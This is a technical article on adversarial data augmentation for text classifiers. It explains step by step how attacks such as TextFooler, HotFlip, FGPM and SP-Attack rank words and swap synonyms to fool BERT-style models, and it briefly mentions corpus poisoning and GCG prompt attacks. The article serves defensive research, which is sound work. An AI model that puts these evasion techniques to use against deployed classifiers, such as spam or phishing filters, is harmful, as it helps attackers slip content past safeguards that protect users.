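# Adversarial data augmentation for text classifiers: training on perturbed copies to resist attacks

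## How attacks on text classifiers work and what the defender does about them

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, or positive or negative for a film review. Some writers would benefit from a wrong label. According to *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, spammers began evading spam filters nearly twenty years earlier, and ready-made toolkits have since made attacks much easier to run.

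Many attacks use adversarial examples, which are texts changed so that the classifier errs even though the correct label stays the same. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the toolkit of that name, gives an example. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", it labelled the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

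One defence is to train the classifier on texts of this kind. The defender alters labelled training texts to make them hard for the model to classify, then adds these perturbed copies to the training set with their original labels. This is called adversarial data augmentation. Following an attack step by step shows what makes a copy hard to classify and why good copies are difficult to produce in bulk.

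### What the classifier computes

Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. Research on this defence usually starts with the base version of BERT, which has about 110 million parameters, or adjustable numbers.

Before such a model processes a text, software cuts it into word pieces, keeping common words whole but sometimes splitting a rare word into several pieces. The model then looks up an embedding for each piece, which is a vector of 768 numbers in BERT's base version. Its layers use the embeddings to compute one score per label, and a last step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model predicts the label with the highest probability.

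Training also needs a loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If a review is positive and the model puts 97% on "positive", the loss is 0.03. At 41% it is 0.89. The gradient is the set of slopes of the loss, one for each number that could change. Fine-tuning computes the gradient for the parameters and adjusts them slightly to reduce the loss, many thousands of times. Anyone with a copy of the model can also hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient for the embeddings of one text, which shows which words the loss is most sensitive to. An outsider who can only submit texts and read the scores has to find those words by trial and error.

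### One attack, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, an attack designed for outsiders of this kind, who see only the model's predictions and confidence scores. Researchers call this setting black-box. In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "This moving film has superb acting" a 0.97 probability of being positive.

The attacker first finds out which words matter by deleting each word in turn, submitting the rest, and recording how far the score for "positive" drops. Suppose the score falls from 0.97 to 0.71 without "superb" and to 0.85 without "moving", and hardly changes without "film" or "acting". The importance scores are then 0.26 for "superb", 0.12 for "moving" and close to zero for the others. If a deletion alone changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score, which ranks the word even higher.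 The attacker then removes function words such as "this" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

Next comes the list of permitted substitutes, the synonym set. For "superb" the attacker takes up to 50 of the nearest words in a collection of word vectors whose makers adjusted it to place synonyms close together, and discards any below a similarity of 0.7. Candidates with a different part of speech go too, so "superbly" is out. The attacker puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, and a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, compares the new sentence with the old one. If the two have drifted too far apart in meaning, the candidate goes the same way as "superbly". The survivors go to the classifier:

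| Text submitted | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| This moving film has excellent acting | 0.96 |
| This moving film has magnificent acting | 0.88 |
| This moving film has resplendent acting | 0.58 |
| This touching film has resplendent acting | 0.55 |
| This emotive film has resplendent acting | 0.46 |
| This affecting film has resplendent acting | 0.41 |

No substitute for "superb" changes the label, so the attacker keeps the most damaging one, "resplendent", and goes on to "moving". The vector list for "moving" also includes "shifting", a synonym in a different sense, but the sentence comparison removes it before it reaches the classifier. "Emotive" and "affecting" both push the probability below one half. When several candidates succeed, TextFooler picks the one whose sentence stays closest to the original, say "affecting", and stops. The attack takes 13 submissions, or queries: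 the original, six deletions and six substitutions.

In 2019, this procedure cut BERT's accuracy on MR, a set of film reviews about 20 words long, from 86.0% to 11.5%. On average, it changed 16.7% of the words and used 166 queries per text. Most of the drop came from the ranking, because accuracy fell only to 68.3% when Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words at random. Without the sentence comparison, the attack cut accuracy to 6.2%, but it also let through sentences such as one in which computer-animated faces are "very diction" where the original had "expressive".

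Even with every filter in place, some altered texts change meaning. Jin and colleagues asked people to label a mix of original reviews and 100 altered ones, and the labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time. The altered reviews came from an attack on an LSTM, an older type of network, which may matter a little. When an alteration really changes a review's meaning, the attacker has wasted an attempt, and a defender who keeps the old label trains the classifier on a wrong example.

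### Why the attacker cannot try everything

The ranking lets an attack avoid searching every possible text. If a text has m replaceable words with n substitutes each, there are (n+1)^m possible texts, including the original, because each word can stay as it is or take one of n other forms. For the invented review, with four replaceable words and 50 substitutes each, that is 51^4, or about 6.8 million texts. Ten replaceable words give 51^10, or roughly 1.2 × 10^17 texts, which would take a classifier about 3,800 years to process at a million texts a second.

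Once the words are ranked, the attacker visits each word once and tries each substitute at most once, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text. More thorough searches exist, and *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared several search methods on the same sets of permitted changes. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, with BERT as the target, ranking by deletion fooled the classifier on 33.7% of texts and took 189 queries per text. The most successful method, which evolves a population of candidate texts, reached 47.2% but took 20,279 queries per text, about a hundred times as many. An attacker with one valuable message might well accept the extra queries for a gain of 13.5 percentage points.

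TextFooler belongs to one of three broad levels of attack, which Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, describe roughly as follows:

- Character-level attacks insert, delete or swap letters, as in "suprb", and a spelling checker can often catch them.
- Word-level attacks replace, insert or delete whole words.
- Sentence-level attacks paraphrase the text, or add a sentence that leaves the correct label as it was.

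### Measuring the damage

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compares defences using four measures that recur in this field. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test texts correctly. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered texts it gets right, is 90%. The attacker skips the ten misclassified texts and attacks the other 90, succeeding on 63 and failing on 27.

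Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, here 27 out of 100, or 27%. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the attacker causes an error, here 63 out of 90, or 70%. The last measure is the average number of queries per attacked text, which is 160 if each successful attack took 100 queries and each failed one took 300. A higher average means the classifier is harder to break.

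Studies divide by different totals when they calculate the attack success rate. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) gives two formulas, one that divides by all test texts and one that divides by only the texts the model first got right. In its experiment on 100 texts, BERT labelled 48 correctly, and 45 of the attacks succeeded. The paper reports a success rate of 93.75%, which is 45 out of 48, while its other formula would give 45%. The experiment shows little else, since 48% accuracy on a task with two labels is no better than guessing. The query count is similarly ambiguous. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) defines it as the average number of queries an attack needs to succeed, which would be 100 instead of 160 in the invented example.

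The definition of a successful attack can also depend on the application. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) counts an attack on a phishing filter as successful only when a phishing message is labeled "legitimate", which is the only error a phisher wants.

The attack success rate can also mislead on its own. Suppose a second classifier gets only 50 of the 100 texts right, and an attack makes it misclassify 25 of those. Its attack success rate is 50%, which looks better than the first classifier's 70%. But it has 25 correct answers left, compared with 27 for the first, and it was much worse on ordinary texts. Reporting clean accuracy and accuracy under attack together avoids this problem.

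All these numbers also depend on how much freedom the attacker has, and they mean little without the rules of the attack. Li and colleagues argue that almost no model stays accurate against an attacker with a huge number of queries, so they set limits for their comparisons. An altered text had to keep a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, each word had at most 50 substitutes, and the attacker could change at most 30% of the words in a news article. The query limit was 50 times the number of words, or about 2,200 for an article of average length. Under these limits, TextFooler cut the accuracy of an undefended BERT classifier on news topics from 94.5% to 19.1%.

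### Classifiers remain vulnerable

Newer models similar to BERT still seem vulnerable to these attacks. In 2025, Wang and Lin ran TextFooler against BERT and two successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. On sentences from film reviews, the attack reduced the models' accuracy from between 92% and 95% to between 7% and 9%. DeBERTa, the newest and largest of the three, did best under attack, by about one percentage point.

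Attacks have also improved. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, built an attack that needs only the classifier's output scores. It keeps a population of altered versions of a text, favours those that bring the classifier nearest to an error, combines their word replacements, and adds new ones at random positions. It draws new replacements from words that fit the few words on either side. The attack reduced a BERT film-review classifier's accuracy from 84.24% to 19.51%, using about 133 queries per text. Two earlier attacks reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 36.49% and 59.76%.

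The attack changed about 21% of the words, or some four in a typical review, nearly twice as many as earlier attacks changed. Singh and colleagues also didn't limit how far the meaning could drift or require replacements to keep the same part of speech, and some of the results read badly. In one example, a "naturally dramatic" film becomes a "naturally whopping" one. A stricter reader would reject some of these texts, so the true fall is probably smaller than 65 points, though it would have to be far smaller to be reassuring.

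### What the defender does

The defender's basic loop is to copy some of the training texts, perturb the copies so that they are hard for the current classifier, give each copy the label of its original, and fine-tune the classifier on originals and copies together. Jin and colleagues tried the simplest version in 2019. They added the altered training reviews that had fooled BERT to the training set and trained BERT again. Accuracy under a fresh TextFooler attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and the attacker had to change 21.0% of the words, up from 16.7%, but the classifier was still far from robust.

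One weakness of this version is that the copies target the classifier as it was before training resumed. Morris and colleagues therefore distinguish between expanding the data once, before training, and adversarial training, which regenerates the altered texts at intervals against the current model. They tested adversarial training on a small LSTM network for film-review sentences. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2.23% to 29.63%, but clean accuracy fell from 77.30% to 61.85%. The network had only 3,000 training texts, and the altered texts replaced the originals instead of joining them, so the size of that loss is a poor guide to other set-ups. Because such losses can occur, researchers on this defence report clean accuracy every time.

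Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the aim of such training its standard mathematical form. They worked on images, but the form carries over to text with one change of notation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here x is a text, y its correct label, θ the classifier's parameters and L the loss. S(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the rules allow, such as all the texts that synonym swaps can produce. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed version on which the current classifier does worst. For the invented review, the swaps in the table raised the loss from 0.03 to 0.89, and the true maximum may be higher. The outer part is the defender's problem of choosing parameters that minimise this worst-case loss on average over all texts,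 where E denotes the average.

This form is appealing because a small loss on the worst allowed version of a text guarantees that no allowed attack on that text can succeed. However, the guarantee holds only for the true maximum, and nobody finds that by searching through 1.2 × 10^17 versions. In practice the defender trains against the worst version that some fast method finds, so the classifier may still fail on others. Most defenders also add the ordinary loss back in to protect accuracy on clean text. For example, Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, minimise the sum of the losses on the original text and its altered copy, weighted equally.

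Since the inner problem is the attacker's, a defender could simply run TextFooler on the training set. The two people work under quite different conditions, though:

| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Fixed while the attack runs | Changes as training goes on |
| What they need | One text that the classifier gets wrong | Many copies, all with correct labels |
| Effort per text | Can spend thousands of queries on a single message | Must be small, because the work recurs across the training set |
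| Access to the model | Often only the output scores | Parameters and gradients |
| Readability | A person must still understand the text as intended | Copies need not read well, or even be text |

The extra computation per text rules out the borrowed attack for many defenders. Yoo and Qi timed TextFooler against BERT on 1,000 IMDB film reviews of about 200 words each. It took 17,268 seconds, nearly five hours. Their IMDB training set had 20,000 reviews, so a single pass over all of it would take about four days at that speed, and adversarial training needs a new pass each time the model has changed. Attacking only part of the set in each round reduces the time, as does a less thorough search.

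Access to the model saves the defender the most work. Most of TextFooler's procedure is for finding out by trial which words matter, and Jin and colleagues note that this step is trivial for anyone who can inspect the gradients. The defender's copies also don't need to be readable. For instance, a classifier can train on embeddings with noise added directly to them, even though the result corresponds to no sentence. Experiments do not all agree on whether training on copies that no attacker would send prepares the classifier for the ones an attacker does send.

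## Making copies by swapping words the gradient points to

The gradient shows which words matter and gives an estimate of how much damage each possible substitute would do, so the defender can choose a swap without testing each one.

### Scoring every substitute at once

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a calculation that most later methods build on. It needs one forward pass, which runs the text through the network to get the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the loss at every embedding in the text.

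Suppose word *a* stands at some position and has the embedding $e_a$. The gradient there, ∇L, holds one slope for each number in the embedding. If the embedding moves by a small amount, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each coordinate's move times its slope, which is the dot product of the move and the gradient. Replacing *a* with *b* moves the embedding by $e_b - e_a$, so the change in loss is about

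$$L(\text{text with } b) - L(\text{text with } a) \approx (e_b - e_a)\cdot \nabla L$$

This is a first-order, or linear, estimate. It treats the loss as a sloping plane and ignores any curve in it.

Take invented embeddings with only two numbers each. The current word sits at (1.0, 2.0) and the gradient there is (0.4, −1.0). Three substitutes are available:

| Substitute's embedding | Move from the current word | Estimated change in loss |
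|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.0) | (0.5, −1.0) | 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 |
| (1.2, 1.8) | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28 |
| (0.5, 2.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7 |

The substitute at (1.5, 1.0) has the highest score, so it goes into the copy. The one at (0.5, 2.5) would lower the loss, making the text easier for the classifier and therefore useless as a hard example.

Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the formula for one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for the character or word present and a 0 for all others in the vocabulary. Their score for replacing *a* with *b* is the slope for *b* minus the slope for *a*. The embedding is the one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding table, so the slope for *b* equals $e_b \cdot \nabla L$, and the embedding formula gives the same score.

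After the backward pass, a single matrix multiplication scores every word in the vocabulary at every position. Testing every swap directly is very slow. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) tried each of BERT's roughly 30,000 vocabulary entries at every position in a text, which makes about 1.3 million versions of an average 43-word news text. The search took 720 seconds per news text and 415 seconds per film review.

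### Several changes, and the first training run

One change is often not enough to fool a classifier, and each swap changes the gradient at all the other positions. HotFlip therefore uses a beam search. It keeps the ten most damaging partly altered texts, recomputes the gradients for each, and extends them by one more change, up to a limit of 10% of the characters.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used this method to attack a news-topic classifier that read text character by character. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an article about Soweto's 100th birthday switched the predicted label from World to Sci/Tech, with 95% confidence. The attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average.

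A beam search for every training text would have been too slow, so for training they took a shortcut. They ran one backward pass per text and applied the highest-scoring flips all at once, to 20% of the characters, although the gradient was out of date after the first flip. They made new copies like this throughout training and then attacked the finished classifiers with the full beam search:

| Training | Errors on clean texts | Attack success rate |
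|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With copies from random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip copies | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Random changes hardly helped, so most of the benefit came from using the gradient to choose the changes. The attack still succeeded on more than two thirds of texts. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to its beam search, which was stronger than the shortcut used to make the training copies.

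### Where the linear estimate fails

The linear estimate of how much a swap raises the loss is usually too small when the classifier is confident. For example, a classifier with two labels might give the correct one a probability of 0.97. Its loss depends on the gap between the two label scores, which is 3.48 here, and the slope of the loss at that point is only 0.03. If a swap narrows the gap by 4, the estimated rise in loss is 0.12. The actual rise is 0.96, because the slope steepens as the classifier becomes less sure. The shortfall grows with the size of the change, but it does not by itself alter the ranking of swaps, because a swap that narrows the gap more always raises the loss more.

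Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, saw errors of this kind in a small LSTM classifier for film reviews. They used the same calculation to find swaps that lower the loss, so that a model could learn little from the text. The estimated change in loss generally had the right sign but could be far too small. In one case the estimate predicted a fall of 0.0012, but the loss fell from 0.4457 to 0.0782. Part of the mismatch may come from their formula, which leaves out the $e_a$ term.

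Errors in the ranking matter more. They can arise because the embeddings of two words may lie far apart, and the loss may curve differently on the way to each substitute. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, compared the estimated ranking with the true one on a model that retrieves passages for search queries. The gradient identified the best token (a word or word piece) 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. That is far better than chance among tens of thousands of tokens, but a defender who always takes the top-ranked word will often miss another that would make a stronger copy.

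The usual remedy is to use the estimate only to make a shortlist. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, picked positions at random, computed the true loss for the 50 tokens with the highest estimates at each, and made the best swap only if it raised the loss. On the text-generating models GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, these swaps did more damage than random swaps at the same positions. Su and colleagues divided a shortlist of 150 candidates among all 30 positions of a passage instead of using them all at one random position, which raised the attack success rate on one retrieval model by 15 to 17 percentage points.

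Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack on language models, uses the same idea to search for strings to add to a prompt. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes adversarial training against that attack for models of many sizes.

### Why the defender still needs a synonym set

Even a perfect estimate would measure only how much a swap raises the loss, and turning a positive review into a negative one can raise it a lot. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie", where the classifier *should* change its answer. In the worked example, suppose the current word is "superb" and the substitute at (1.5, 1.0) is "dreadful". The highest-scoring copy would then condemn the film but still carry the label "positive". A synonym set would exclude "dreadful", so the defender would take the substitute that scored 0.28, which gives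 an easier copy with the correct label.

Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a word swap only if the two words had the same part of speech and an embedding similarity of at least 0.8. They also ruled out function words and other forms of the same word. Under these rules, one or two swaps could fool a film-review classifier on only 41 texts, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. In one of them, "good" became "terrific" in an otherwise very negative sentence. HotFlip can also run without such rules, but *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) notes that the resulting texts may look unnatural to readers.

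A higher similarity threshold gives closer synonyms but slows the search. At 0.5, Li, Liu and Gao got "award-winning" as a replacement for "charming". At 0.9 they got "lovely", but the search ran much slower because it had to reject most of the high-ranked candidates. Researchers still build synonym sets in much the same way. *S-GBT* (2026), which aims to prove that a classifier withstands synonym swaps, takes each word's nearest neighbours within a fixed distance. Because the distance between word vectors doesn't depend on the sentence, some poor synonyms get through, and they can make a copy's label wrong.

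### Fast Gradient Projection Method

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, wanted synonym swaps that were cheap enough to make fresh throughout training. Their attack, FGPM for short, builds a copy in five steps:

1. For each word in the original text, list the words within a distance of 0.5, using word vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart.
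2. Run one forward and one backward pass on the current text to get the gradient at every word.
3. For each word, find the synonym with the highest value of $(e_b - e_a)\cdot\nabla L$.
4. Compare these best synonyms across the whole text and make the one swap with the highest value.
5. If the classifier now errs and less than 25% of the words have changed, stop. Otherwise return to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds.

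The method is named for the geometry of its score, a dot product that equals the gradient's length times the distance the swap moves in the gradient's direction. In the worked example, the gradient has length 1.08 and the best swap moves 1.11 along it, which again gives 1.2. The method always takes synonyms from the original word's list, so swapping the same position twice cannot move the meaning further and further away.

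Earlier synonym attacks query the classifier with every synonym of every word in each round. FGPM replaces those queries with one backward pass. It took 8 seconds to attack 200 news articles on a convolutional network (CNN) and 29 seconds on an LSTM, while a greedy attack that tries the synonyms on the classifier took 276 and 643 seconds. Across three datasets and three models, FGPM was nearly 20 times faster than the greedy attack on average. It was about as strong as most of the other attacks. On the CNN, FGPM cut accuracy on the 200 articles from 87.5% to 37.5%, the same as a much slower attack that weighs words by importance. An attack that evolves a population of texts cut accuracy to 30.0%, but FGPM was about 970 times faster on average. FGPM was weaker against an LSTM that sorted Yahoo questions by topic, leaving 17.0% accuracy compared with 5.5% for the evolutionary attack.

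During training, Wang and colleagues generate a copy of each text against the current parameters and minimise a loss with three parts:

$$0.5\,L(x) + 0.5\,L(x') + 0.5\,\lVert F(x) - F(x')\rVert$$

Here x is the original text, x′ is its copy, and F gives the logits, the raw label scores before the classifier turns them into probabilities. The last part, logit pairing, penalises the classifier for scoring the original and the copy differently, even when it labels both correctly. For example, if the classifier gives an original the logits 2.0 for "positive" and −1.5 for "negative", and gives the copy 0.5 and 0.1, it labels both positive. The two label losses, weighted by half, add up to 0.27. If the last part uses Euclidean length, the pairing adds 1.10, so most of the loss comes from the distance between the two sets of scores.

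Wang and colleagues trained networks with different parts of this loss and ran FGPM against them on the same 200 news articles. These are the accuracies under attack, with a bidirectional LSTM that reads each text in both directions as the third network:

| Training loss | CNN | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 37.5% | 31.0% | 32.0% |
| Originals and copies | 78.0% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
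| Originals and pairing, without the copies' label loss | 40.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% |
| All three parts | 88.0% | 88.0% | 87.5% |

Most of the gain in accuracy under attack came from training on the labeled copies. Pairing added ten points for the CNN but only one for the bidirectional LSTM, and it added almost nothing without the label loss on the copies. With all three parts, the CNN's clean accuracy on the full test set fell only slightly, from 92.3% to 91.8%. The weights of 0.5 don't seem critical, because the CNN's accuracy under attack stayed between 85.5% and 88.0% when Wang and colleagues varied them from 0.1 to 0.9.

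The defended CNN got 178 of the 200 articles right before the attack and 176 after it, so protection was almost complete. However, with so few articles, each one changes accuracy by half a percentage point, and the networks were far smaller than BERT. The attacks in these tests also swapped synonyms, as the training copies did. Protection was less complete on the Yahoo questions, where the defended CNN fell from 72.0% to 64.0% under FGPM.

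### A2T

Yoo and Qi designed their attack, A2T (short for "Attacking to Training"), for BERT and RoBERTa. A2T uses the gradient only to decide which words to change first. A word's importance is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient at its embedding, so a gradient of (0.4, −1.0) gives an importance of 1.4. If the model splits a word into pieces, A2T averages over the pieces. Ranking all the words in a text takes one forward and one backward pass, while TextFooler needs an extra forward pass for each word.

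A2T then proceeds much as TextFooler does, but it tries at most 20 synonyms for each word instead of 50 and takes them from lists prepared in advance. Because A2T queries the classifier about the substitutes, the errors in HotFlip's ranking of substitutes don't affect it. These queries require more forward passes, so Yoo and Qi allow only 200 queries per text during training, compared with 2,000 in testing. If every synonym passes the checks, 200 queries cover about ten words.

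A substitute must have the same part of speech as the original word and a similarity to it of at least 0.8, and the attack can change at most 10% of the words. The altered text as a whole must also have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original. TextFooler makes this last comparison with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which can use 9 GB of a graphics card's memory. A2T uses a version of DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT, which needs about a tenth as much. With both changes, A2T takes about a third as long as TextFooler.

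Even so, the attack and the training cannot share one graphics card, because the classifier's own training takes up so much memory. Yoo and Qi therefore make the copies before each epoch, which is one pass through the training data, instead of before each batch:

1. Train for one epoch on the originals.
2. Shuffle the training set and attack its texts one after another. Skip those on which the attack fails, and stop when the copies amount to 20% of the training set.
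3. Train for one epoch on the originals and copies together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice more, with new copies against the updated classifier each time.

Yoo and Qi varied the number of copies from zero to 100% of the number of IMDB training reviews, and 20% gave the most robust classifier. For the 20,000 reviews, that is about 4,000 copies per epoch. The copies get out of date as the parameters change during the epoch.

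These are their results for BERT, with A2T itself as the attacker:

| Task | Attack success rate, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 42.9% → 12.7% | 93.97% → 94.49% |
| MR film-review sentences | 20.9% → 13.2% | 85.40% → 85.61% |
| Yelp reviews | 25.4% → 11.5% | 96.34% → 96.68% |
| SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 53.3% → 15.6% | 90.29% → 90.16% |

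Clean accuracy rose slightly on three of the four tasks, so A2T avoids the heavy losses that Morris and colleagues saw with a small network. But part of the fall in the attack success rate would have happened with any additional data. Training on IMDB reviews translated into German and back, with no attack involved, lowered the rate to 33.1%. The starting rates are low because the rules are strict. TextFooler, with looser rules, fooled the undefended IMDB classifier on 85.0% of texts and the trained one on 66.0%.

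Researchers still rank words and then substitute them. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks and adversarial training for Bangla classifiers, includes a recipe that does this.

### SP-Defense

Xu and colleagues began by observing that existing attacks often succeed by changing only one word. On film reviews, 49.2% of TextFooler's adversarial examples and 66.2% of those from another attack, CLARE, changed a single word. The same words also recurred across examples. For instance, a classifier repeatedly labeled business news as technology news when "online" was inserted.

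They then measured how often each word in BERT's vocabulary could change a correct label by replacing one word in a text, whether or not the result made sense. On news, 95% of the words could do this to at least 6.5% of texts, and the most powerful 0.1% could do it to as many as 38.7%. On film reviews, the figures were 12.4% and 49.4%. Their attack, SP-Attack, tries the 50 most powerful words at different positions and, from the texts that fool the classifier, picks the one that is most fluent and similar to the original.

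SP-Defense trains against changes of this kind with three sorts of perturbed copy, each with one word replaced:

- **Gradient-based copies** use the swap with the highest HotFlip score across the whole vocabulary, with no synonym set. Xu and colleagues write the formula in terms of the correct label's log probability instead of the loss, so they look for the lowest value.
- **Random copies** put a random vocabulary word in a random position. The power of ordinary words makes this less pointless than it sounds.
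- **Special-word copies** insert a word that is much more frequent in texts with some other label, such as a technology word in a business article. The difference in log frequency must exceed 1, which is about 2.7 times as often with natural logarithms. These copies cover words outside the classifier's vocabulary, which the gradient cannot score.

Half of each training batch is gradient-based copies. The other half is a random choice among originals, random copies and special-word copies. If the three are equally likely, about one text in six is an original. Training starts from a fine-tuned classifier and continues for another 20,000 batches.

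Xu and colleagues had a more accurate way to estimate the power of each word. They masked each position in turn and computed the gradient there, so the estimate did not start from the embedding of the word they wanted to replace. In the same amount of time, this came closer than the ordinary estimate to the result of trying everything. But it needs a forward and a backward pass for each word, while the ordinary estimate needs only one of each for the whole text, so they used the ordinary one for training.

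The table gives the attack success rate of SP-Attack on BERT:

| Task | No defence | Random copies only | A2T | SP-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 82.7% | 66.2% | 62.7% | 33.7% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 93.5% | 84.2% | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 82.1% | 77.9% | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% | 89.2% | 87.3% | 64.4% |

The advantage over A2T ranged from 29 points on news to less than one on SST2. With DistilBERT as the classifier, SP-Defense did not help on the MR reviews, where the attack success rate was 73.2% before and 73.4% after. The gains extended to some attacks that can change several words. The success rates of TextFooler, CLARE and a third attack fell in 20 of 24 comparisons.

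The journal *Expert Systems* published the work in July 2025. The MIT News article *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) reported that the method cut attack success from 66% to 33.7% and that the team had released its software for anyone to use. The 66% appears to be the result for random copies on news, where A2T came closer to the method. Chandler's example is a bank that wants a classifier to stop its chatbot from giving financial advice.

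### What the methods drop for speed

All of these methods take their basic moves from attacks, but they economise in different places:

| Method | Taken from attacks | Dropped for speed |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip training | Gradient scores for every possible flip | Beam search, and a new gradient after each flip |
| FGPM | Synonym lists, and one swap at a time until the classifier errs | Trying each synonym on the classifier, checking parts of speech, comparing whole sentences |
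| A2T | TextFooler's search and its checks on meaning | Ranking by deletion, the large sentence encoder, long searches |
| SP-Defense | HotFlip's score, and words typical of another label | Synonym lists, all checks on meaning, and any test of whether the copy fools the classifier |

FGPM's missing checks let errors into its texts. In one, a "high school student" becomes a "high school schoolchildren", and in another, "doing another course" becomes "fact another course". Neither swap changes the question's topic, so the copies' labels are still correct. This is due more to the task, topic classification, than to FGPM, and omitting the same checks would be riskier with reviews.

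SP-Defense has a much higher risk of mislabeling its copies, since it can replace "superb" with "dreadful". Yet BERT's clean accuracy rose from 93.7% to 94.3% on news and fell by at most 1.3 points elsewhere. One possible reason is that a single word rarely decides the topic of a 43-word news text. The largest loss was on SST2, where the texts average only 20 words and one adjective can determine the sentiment.

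The comparison between SP-Defense and A2T also favours SP-Defense somewhat, because SP-Defense trains on copies with one word changed and SP-Attack changes one word too. The test is still reasonable, because Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the altered text kept a similarity above 0.8 to the original. Human readers also judged that SP-Attack had preserved the correct label in 87% of the news texts and 93% of the film reviews.

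## Adding bounded noise to the word embeddings

SP-Defense trains on copies that may make no sense as sentences, and a defender can go further by adding noise to the word embeddings instead of changing the text. The classifier looks up the embeddings of a text, and the training program adds a small noise vector to them before the first layer. The noisy embeddings match no word, so the defender needs no synonym set, grammar check or search through substitutes. The original label still applies as long as the noise is small, so the defender sets a limit on the vector's length, called the norm bound.

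### One step along the gradient

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, carried this idea over from images to text, and presented it at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2017. Their noise is a single step in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss at the embeddings of the whole text, joined into one long vector. ‖g‖ is the length of that vector and ε is the norm bound. Dividing by the length leaves only the direction, and multiplying by ε gives the noise the largest length the bound permits. (Miyato and colleagues write the formula with a minus sign, because they use the gradient of the correct label's log probability, which falls as the loss rises.)

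As an example, suppose a one-word text has the embedding (1.0, 2.0), a loss gradient of (0.3, −0.4) and a noise bound of 0.1. The gradient's length is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, so its direction is (0.6, −0.8) and the noise is (0.06, −0.08). The classifier trains on the embedding (1.06, 1.92) with the label unchanged. The linear estimate of the rise in loss is 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.05, the highest for any noise of length 0.1.

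The training loss is the sum of the loss on the clean text and the loss on the noisy embeddings. Each update therefore needs two forward and two backward passes, one pair to find the noise and one to learn from it. This takes far less computation than the hundreds of queries that an attack such as A2T can make on a single text.

Random noise of the same length has much less effect. A 20-word text has about 15,000 numbers in its embeddings in BERT's base version, and with that many dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction. Typically, only about 1/124 of its length lies along the gradient, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Miyato and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise on IMDB with an LSTM. The error rate on clean reviews was 7.39% without noise, 7.20% with random noise and 6.21% with gradient noise. A variant penalises any change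 in the classifier's own prediction instead of using the label, so it could also train on 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Its error rate was 5.91%.

A model trained against noise of fixed length could make the noise negligible by learning very long embeddings. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the embeddings so that each coordinate has an average of zero and a variance of one over the training texts. One bound that worked well on IMDB was 5.0. Spread over a 239-word review, noise of that length moves each word by only about 0.3, while an embedding of 256 rescaled numbers has a typical length of 16.

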